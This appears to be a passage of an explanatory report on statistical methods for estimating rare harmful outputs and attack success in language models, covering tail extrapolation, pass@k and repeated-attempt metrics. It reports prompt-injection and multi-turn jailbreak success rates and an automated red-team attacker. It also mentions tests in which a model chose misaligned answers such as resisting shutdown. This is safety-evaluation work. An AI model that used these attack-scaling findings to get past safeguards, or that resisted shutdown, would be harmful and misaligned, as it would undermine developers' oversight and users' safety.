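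RareTrap uses a second model, the surrogate, to convert 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, so that a small change to the numbers gives a similar prompt. The method needs only responses from the target. It starts with 200 runs and stops there if at least 20 of them show the event. It stopped at this stage in 16 of the 40 open-weight cases.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort closely resemble the worked example. The intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. This gives a probability of about 0.034% from 3,700 runs. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens far more often, with a probability of 1.3%. In nearly every such case, it used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. The frontier models, unlike the open-weight ones, sampled their outputs at random, so these two probabilities reflect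 chance in the outputs as well as the prompts.

These figures are only reference measures because the constructed prompts are far from ordinary requests. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts first sent to Claude. The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a very long output was 54.5% with the model itself as surrogate and 0.93% with a small Qwen model. Results also varied with prompt length. Qwen3-14B's probability of extreme repetition was 0.37% with 20-token prompts, 0.04% with 40 tokens and 1.2% with 80. Comparisons between models are meaningful only if the surrogate and all the settings are the same, and even then they may not hold for other prompts.

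For four open-weight cases, Eshra and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and compared the results with direct sampling. In each case, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by this check. The procedure stalled at the same threshold for two consecutive levels when they used Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate and 100 random numbers instead of 200, and they give no estimate for that case.

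### Splitting outputs as the model writes

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also apply step-by-step sampling to the outputs for a fixed prompt. They repeatedly edit a completion and accept or reject each edit. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured how readable a small model's stories were, not how safe the model was.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the target model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by signals from inside the model about where they are heading. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

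Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, seem to be turning harmful. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The copies then continue independently. If 5 of the 50 end up harmful, and no other answer does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased even if the signals are useless, though it will then be imprecise. Because every word comes from the target, testers need no separate sampling model and can reuse the same answers if they later change the definition of the event. A sampling model aimed at the old definition might hardly ever produce the outputs that the new definition adds. As in subset simulation, though, copies that share a beginning are not independent, so fifty harmful answers that continue one shared opening are weaker evidence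 than fifty that began separately.

### Choosing a method and checking it

The main choice is whether to vary the output, which gives the elicitation probability for one prompt, or the input, which gives the rate across a distribution of requests. Access to the model then limits which methods the evaluator can use.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Runs | Brute-force check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
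| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Output | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 per prompt | 10,000 direct samples per prompt |
| Importance sampling, Kim and colleagues | Input; several outputs per input | Responses only | Usually more than a fifth of direct sampling | A billion runs simulated from stored answers |
| Importance sampling, Wu and Hilton | Input | Model weights | 65,536 model calls | 4.3 billion random inputs |
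| Subset simulation, Eshra and colleagues | Input | Responses only | 200 to 3,700 | Direct sampling in four cases |
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Output | Internal representations | Depends on the number of parallel answers | Direct sampling where events are common enough |

The run counts are not directly comparable because the events differ in rarity and a run may be one token or a long answer. The table also does not include the work of preparing a sampling model.

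A tester can check any of these methods against direct sampling on an event that is common enough. The tester might choose a lower severity threshold or a riskier prompt, so that the probability is around 1 in 1,000, and draw 100,000 direct samples. These would contain about 100 events, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. If the fast method's estimate disagrees with this rate, there is little reason to trust the method at 1 in a million. If they agree, the tester has ruled out many mistakes in the code and the weights, but the rarer event may still arise in a way that the more common one does not, as kind Y did in the example.

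Repeating the estimate with different random numbers shows the sampling noise, but every repetition may miss the same kind of failure. A second sampling distribution, built from different assumptions, is more likely to find it. If the two distributions give estimates of 0.006% and 0.010%, both with narrow intervals, the tester should look for harmful outputs that appeared under only one of them.

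## Extrapolating to more queries than were tested

Importance sampling and subset simulation produce the event, or something close to it, during the test. A tester can also estimate a risk without seeing the event, by scoring how close each test input came to causing it and extrapolating from the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this avoids deliberately provoking severe failures, which can itself be dangerous. However, the extrapolation requires an assumption about a part of the distribution where there are no data.

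### Three kinds of tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind such extrapolations, describes how the highest of many independent values is distributed. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed form as the sample grows, that form belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family applies to heavy tails, which shrink only as a power of the score. The Weibull family applies to scores with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family to tails in between, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions.

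A second result concerns all the values above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, their excesses over u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S > u + y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

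Suppose 5% of runs score above u, and σ is 1.

| Shape ξ | Runs above u + 1 | Runs above u + 5 | Runs above u + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| −0.2 | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |

The three tails are hard to tell apart just above the threshold, where a test has most of its data, but ten units above it the first two differ by a factor of about 90. The method also requires a finely graded numerical scale, because the shape of the tail is undefined on an ordinal scale.

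### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones and colleagues apply the theory to elicitation probabilities instead of severity scores. They ask how high the elicitation probability of the worst input, or query, will be when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. From it they forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and Q(n) is the forecast of it.
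- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level τ. It is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) = τ.
- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the event when each is sent once. To forecast it, they simulate n elicitation probabilities, using the test results for ordinary queries and the extrapolated Q for those rarer than any in the test.

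The aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a straight line through them would soon give impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p to a score with no limits,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.1% becomes −1.93, 10% becomes −0.83 and 90% becomes 2.25. If these scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale:

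log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of b reversed, which seems to be a slip.)

Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. They offer this as intuition, and the case for the method rests mainly on how well its forecasts did.

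### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 0.50%, 0.20%, 0.15%, 0.09%, 0.07%, 0.05%, 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.025% and 0.02%. The usual convention assigns the i-th highest of M scores a share of i/(M + 1), so the shares run from 1/1,000 to 10/1,000. Converting the probabilities to scores and fitting the line gives a = −4.92 and b = −15.10.

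For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so ψ = −(11.51 − 15.10)/(−4.92) = −0.73, which converts to a probability of 13%. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the event about once in eight attempts, compared with once in 200 for the worst query in the test. The forecast is 3.6% for 10,000 queries and 27% for a million. The line also gives a behaviour frequency of about 1 in 60,000 for queries with an elicitation probability above 10%.

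The forecast depends heavily on the top score. If the worst test query had a probability of 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 9%, and if it had 1%, the forecast would be 22%. Five events in 1,000 samples of that query give a 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.16%, which includes both values. The ten highest-scoring queries therefore need many more samples than the rest, or one of the methods that measure an elicitation probability with less compute.

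### How the forecasts did

For their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, the event was one specific harmful answer, whose probability they could calculate without sampling. They divided the queries into small test sets and large sets that simulated deployment, then compared each forecast with the actual result in the large set. For worst-query risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the transformed scores.

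| Average error, in powers of ten | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Most were still useful, since 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The average absolute error was below 0.02, because the probability of one exact answer is usually tiny.

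Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test was off by a factor of about 3. But the forecasts extended to only 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were fairly high, which leaves less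 room for a forecast to be off by a large factor.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal method. When no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the method's advantage was small in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

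Angell and colleagues forecast a related quantity, the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ, that chance is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased queries and found that it reliably predicted the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original query must have had versions in both sets.

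### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the Gumbel-tail forecast mathematically and identified three sources of error. The first is noise in the positions of the ten highest scores. The convention i/(M + 1) places those scores, especially the top one, at less extreme positions than they occupy on average, which makes the forecast too high. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast for 100 times as many queries as were tested will on average equal the expected maximum for 460 times as many. This bias probably explains part of the overestimation that Jones and colleagues found. Schwarzer and Niekum derived adjusted positions that remove the bias but not the noise.

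The second source of error is curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The third is a dangerous kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, so the line describes only the other queries. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a straight line can correct for curvature, but it can't account for a kind of query that was missing from the test.

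Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts, using 85,601 marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. The event they forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. For eleven open-weight models, they fitted the line to tests of 44 prompts and compared the forecasts with results from larger sets of various sizes. For every model, the forecast was typically too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest actual probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and model size made no consistent difference.

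This test is harder than the one Jones and colleagues set, and in some ways unfair. Their smallest test sets had 100 queries, and choosing each model's worst deployment size exaggerates the typical error. In another experiment with one small model and a similar measure, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast to ten times the number of prompts tested. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts and slightly too high with 5,000. Still, a real deployment is more like WildChat, whose prompts people wrote for many different purposes, than like the misuse queries, which all came from a single generating prompt for each substance.

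Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its highest scores lie close to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error about 60-fold. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts made the models' replies collapse, mostly into asterisks. A gentler version left the model nearly unchanged and cut the squared error about threefold. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, and advise checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

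### When test queries differ from real ones

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues set up their experiments so that this was true. If the test prompts are synthetic, a forecast for 100,000 queries applies to 100,000 more prompts from the same generator, which may be very different from users' requests. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a beta test, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it.

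If the test's only problem is the wrong mix of queries, the tester can correct for it. Suppose the 999 queries in the worked example came from the equal-parts suite, in which inputs with both properties A and B made up 25% of the total, against 0.1% in real use. Suppose also that all the highest scores belong to such inputs. These inputs are 250 times as common in the test as in real use, so 100,000 real queries correspond to only 400 test queries, and the forecast falls from 13% to 0.17%. The independent suite can err the other way. If A and B occur together in 4% of real queries but 0.5% of test queries, 100,000 real queries correspond to 800,000 test queries, and the forecast rises to 26%.

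When the real mix of queries is unknown, a limit on how much it differs from the test mix can still help. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if high-scoring queries are at most ρ times as common in real use as in the test, the tester can allow for the difference by forecasting for ρn queries instead of n. The forecast is still subject to the other errors.

Extrapolation can fail even when test and deployment queries are similar overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different maxima. In their example, an average of two unusual queries in every n is enough to determine the highest score among n.

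A tester can partly check the forecast by splitting the test. With 10,000 queries, the tester can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the rest, and repeat this with other random selections. Large errors would be a reason to distrust the longer forecast. Small errors would be encouraging, but this check can't account for queries too rare to be among the 10,000.

### Whether the shape of a tail distinguishes models

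Jones and colleagues assume a tail shape. One could also estimate the shape parameter ξ for each model and compare the results, since two models might have the same mean and tail mean but different chances of extreme scores. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ adds information beyond the mean and tail mean. Four open-weight models continued up to 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Detoxify classifier gave each continuation a probability of being toxic.

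Zhou's protocol has five checks that a pair of models must pass before anyone compares their shapes:

1. The means are practically equal, meaning that the 95% interval for their difference lies within a small tolerance set in advance.
2. The tail means of the worst 10% are practically equal in the same sense.
3. Each model has enough scores above the threshold, at least 500.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
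5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

A claim that the shapes differ then requires confidence intervals that do not overlap and a difference of more than 0.10.

The sample size comes from the standard error of ξ, which is approximately (1 + ξ)/√N for N scores above the threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each model needs

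N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

For ξ near 0 and Δ = 0.10, the formula gives about 1,570 scores above the threshold. If the threshold is the 95% quantile, getting that many takes about 31,400 prompts. Zhou's full rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with 1,500 scores, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of cases. It detected a true difference of 0.10 in fewer than half of cases, regardless of the number of scores.

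The third check was useful in a pilot that compared a model with a version of itself whose inputs had added noise. The estimates of ξ differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but by only 0.009 with 30,000. The goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fits from 2,000 prompts. The standard error formula, applied to the pilot's 100 scores above the threshold, gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the difference, so the gap of 0.28 could easily be sampling error.

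The fifth check ruled out another false finding. At the 97% quantile, a difference of 0.14 between two models passed the first four checks but failed the fifth because the estimates shifted too much at neighbouring thresholds.

### Scores that cannot exceed 1

The fourth check revealed a problem with the scale. On the raw probabilities, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95% quantile, which would mean extremely heavy tails, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted three of the four models badly. At the 99% quantile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo dropped from 1.2 to −1.0 because many of its highest scores were crowded just below 1. Zhou then converted each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. The distribution then fitted all four models at the 99% quantile, with ξ between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were no longer heavy.

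Zhou attributes the apparent heavy tails to the upper limit of 1, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Most toxicity scores were far below 1, where the logit is nearly the same as the logarithm, and taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The shape parameter ξ therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the model. Anyone who reports ξ should state the scale, and comparing models makes sense only if their scores are all on the same scale.

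After the transformation, only one pair of models had practically equal means and tail means. Their shapes differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals, so Zhou rejected the claim that shape adds information. The evidence is thin because, at the 99% quantile, 30,000 prompts leave only 300 scores per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. By Zhou's formula, 300 scores are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou claims only that no effect was detected in the one suitable pair.

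### What this means for the forecasts

Zhou's finding does not contradict Jones and colleagues, who forecast quantiles and do not compare shapes between models. They also avoid the problem of bounded scores by converting probabilities to ψ, which has no upper limit. Zhou's light tails on the logit scale are consistent with a Gumbel-type tail, but they describe the toxicity of individual outputs, whereas the forecasts concern how elicitation probabilities vary between queries.

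Uncertainty about ξ affects how much confidence a forecast deserves. Jones and colleagues in effect fix ξ at 0, which avoids a very noisy estimate, but ten scores are too few to test well whether 0 is right. With N = 10, the standard error of ξ is about 0.3. In the worked example, if the scale of the tail stays the same and only its shape changes, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.9% when ξ is −0.3, 13% when it is 0 and 93% when it is 0.3. The published method gives only the 13%, with no interval. The best evidence for fixing ξ at 0 is the method's record on held-out queries, and a developer with a new kind of behaviour or a new source of prompts does not have that evidence yet.

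## Reporting repeated attempts in capability and misuse tests

A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds needs every refund to be right. Someone who wants malware from the same model can ask fifty times and keep the one program that works. An average success rate is a poor guide for either, because the company depends on the model's worst runs and the misuser on its best. Both need to know what happens when the model attempts the same task several times.

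### At least one success, all successes and the worst run

Two measures cover most cases. For one task, pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Pass@k came from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to be right each time. In a misuse test, a "success" is the attacker's, so pass@k measures risk and is usually reported as the attack success rate at k attempts.

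For a task on which each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Testers don't know p. If they run the task n times and c runs succeed, the unbiased estimates for any k up to n are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas average over every set of k runs that the tester could have picked. One success in 20 runs gives a pass@10 of 50%, because a random ten of the 20 include the successful run half the time.

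Substituting the observed rate c/n for p makes estimates of pass@k too low and estimates of pass^k too high on average. For one success in 20 runs, it gives a pass@10 of 40% instead of 50%. A task with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 16.8%, but the estimates from this substitution would average about 23% over repeated tests of 20 runs.

Both estimates require interchangeable runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that runs are interchangeable only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. An agent that deletes a customer's record on its first attempt has changed the task for its second. A tester can restore the database between runs, but a real company or attacker often can't.

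For outcomes with a severity score, the corresponding measure is worst-of-k, the highest severity among k runs. If the runs are independent and each exceeds severity τ with probability p(τ), the worst score exceeds τ with probability 1 − (1 − p(τ))^k. The area under this curve, plotted against τ, is the expected worst score. A worst-of-k figure is useless without its k, because the expected worst score depends on the number of runs. Systems A and B from the first section had the same pass rate and the same mean severity. Their expected worst scores are 1.6 for A and 1.7 for B in ten runs, but 4.0 for A and 7.4 for B in 100 runs.

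### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of runs. If every task had a success rate of 10%, ten tries would succeed on 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1% of tasks. But suppose half the tasks are impossible for the model and it succeeds on the other half 20% of the time. The average is still 10%, and ten tries now succeed on only

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 44.6%

of tasks. More tries could never take this above 50%.

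Variation in success rates between tasks has the opposite effect on pass^k and raises it. A model with an average success rate of 80% might succeed 80% of the time on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 0.8^8 = 16.8%. Or it might always succeed on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest, which gives a pass^8 of 80%. A company could use the second model only for the tasks it can do, but the first model sometimes fails on every task.

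For a given average success rate, variation between tasks always lowers pass@k and raises pass^k. Testers therefore have to compute either measure for each task before averaging across tasks, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does with 507 business tasks and 20 runs of each.

Real results lie between the extremes. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of online-shop tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, if all tasks had been equally hard, and 61% if the model had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others.

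*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) has more recent figures for agents that do multi-stage data analysis. On one group of 48 tasks with three attempts each, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312. It therefore succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15, leaving 11 tasks with mixed results. It never succeeded on another group of 18 tasks, so both measures were zero for that group.

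### Network attacks and time horizons

In April and May 2026, AISI reported how far AI models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It gave both the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that completed all 32. An average of 16 steps could mean that every attempt stopped halfway, or that half the attempts took over the network and half failed at the start. The difference matters a lot to an attacker who can retry, because only in the second case did any attempt succeed.

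Completions measure that risk better, but there are few of them. Three completions in ten attempts have a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. For an attacker with ten tries, the chance of at least one completion is therefore between about 50% and almost 100%, provided that the attempts are independent and the defenders don't react. The chance of completing eight in a row is at most about 3%. The tool is therefore a serious threat even though it is unreliable. All ten attempts were on one network, so the interval doesn't account for how much success would vary between networks.

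The average number of steps completed is more useful when no attempt finishes. It can show that a model has improved from 5 steps to 20 even though its completion rate is still zero. Predicting how soon the model will finish the task is harder, because the last steps may be the most difficult.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises a model's capability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about 3 hours. The 50% horizon may matter more to users who can retry and check the results, but anyone who has to rely on a single run should care more about the 80% horizon.

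Even an 80% success rate is low for many purposes. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If such a curve passed through 80% at 3 hours and 50% at 16 hours, it would reach 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about 4 minutes. This is only an illustration, since 16 hours is a lower bound and the tasks may not determine the top of the curve well. If the 50% horizon were longer and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon shorter.

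A 50% time horizon of 16 hours also doesn't determine how often a model succeeds when it can retry. Five tries would succeed on 97% of 16-hour tasks if the model has an even chance on each try, but on only 50% if it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's success on a benchmark may not carry over to what people achieve with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They could attempt each task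 as often as they liked, so the trial measured success within the time allowed, not success per attempt.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit from the models, but its results are compatible with a completion rate two and a half times as high with a model as without one. The interval is wide because so few participants completed the tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

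Participants with models made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

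The 21 of 22 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people pass through successive steps, so a group that starts better will tend to lead at many later steps too. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after the trial. I would still give that analysis some weight, because it uses far more of the data than the nine completions do.

The trial also provides little evidence about current systems, since its models date from mid-2025. People with a better model or more than eight weeks might complete tasks that the trial's participants only partly finished.

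### Attack success by number of attempts

Developers have begun to publish such figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something an agent reads, such as a web page. In VentureBeat's comparison of what four developers had published by spring 2026, only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Additional safeguards cut the single-attempt rate by almost half, to 9.7%, but cut the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter, to 57.1%.

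The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows Anthropic's results with extended thinking and without additional safeguards. The last column is a calculation of how many scenarios would have had a success if every attempt in that test had been equally likely to succeed.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if all scenarios were alike |
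|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same success rate per attempt, but that rate doesn't show how differently the successes were spread across scenarios. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked. A developer could fix that one scenario, whereas the coding results suggest a more general weakness.

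Anthropic also reports an external benchmark on which the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Fifteen independent attempts with a 3.1% chance each would produce at least one success 38% of the time, so here too the successes were concentrated. The comparison between companies is inexact because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may include some.

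Differences between models can be much larger than this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the security company Gray Swan. In those results, the share of cases compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

### Predicting many attempts from few

The unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs per task, which is expensive if k is 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100. They assume that the success probability varies between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They estimate both from the number of successes on each request.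 The share of requests that yield at least one success in N attempts is then approximately

S(N) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If the tester has already measured S(n) for a smaller number n, the constant drops out:

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 73% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unsuccessful share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. That share falls from 27% to about 11%, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 89%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a smaller α makes risk grow faster with the number of attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.)

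They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two graders. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative, which uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In one case, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 attempts that success on 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. In two other cases, they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 320 and 223.

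These tests were fairly easy in that they produced plenty of successes to learn from. With 1,000 attempts, every combination succeeded on at least 72% of requests. For a well-defended model, most requests would produce no successes in 100 attempts, and it would be hard to distinguish a success probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero using the data. The beta distribution assumes that the probability isn't zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% with enough attempts. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a single beta distribution also fits badly when some requests succeed almost every time and others very rarely.

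### Attackers who adapt

Feng and colleagues' attempts are independent, but a real attacker learns from failures. Suppose an attacker's 400th wording is the first to succeed, and the attacker then uses only that wording, which works 60% of the time. The success rate is 1 in 400 during the search and 60% afterwards, so an average over all queries depends mostly on when the counting stops. Adding a thousand unskilled attackers would also lower the average without making the skilled one less dangerous.

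Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the two tests ranked the models differently. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, moving from single prompts to conversations raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro.

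The number of attempts explains only some of this. The conversations contained about five attacking prompts on average. If the higher figures are rates per conversation, and each prompt was an independent attempt that succeeded at the single-prompt rate, they should be about 12% for GPT-5.4, 16% for Opus 4.6 and 99% for Nova Micro. The actual figure is close to this for Opus 4.6, much higher for GPT-5.4 and far lower for Nova Micro. The prompts in the two tests probably differed in more than their number, so the higher figures can't be calculated from the single-prompt rates.

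The result also depends on who is attacking. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in a small share of the same set. A rate measured with the human testers would have greatly understated the success rate of anyone with a tool like GPT-Red. Willison (2026) says that 6,000 failed attempts in another test don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures limit the success rate to 0.05% per attempt, but only for attempts of the same kind.

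Some tests overstate the risk from real attackers. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually know the target system less well, and each further attempt increases their risk of detection. However, the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, and it might have done better if it had practised on Opus 5 itself.

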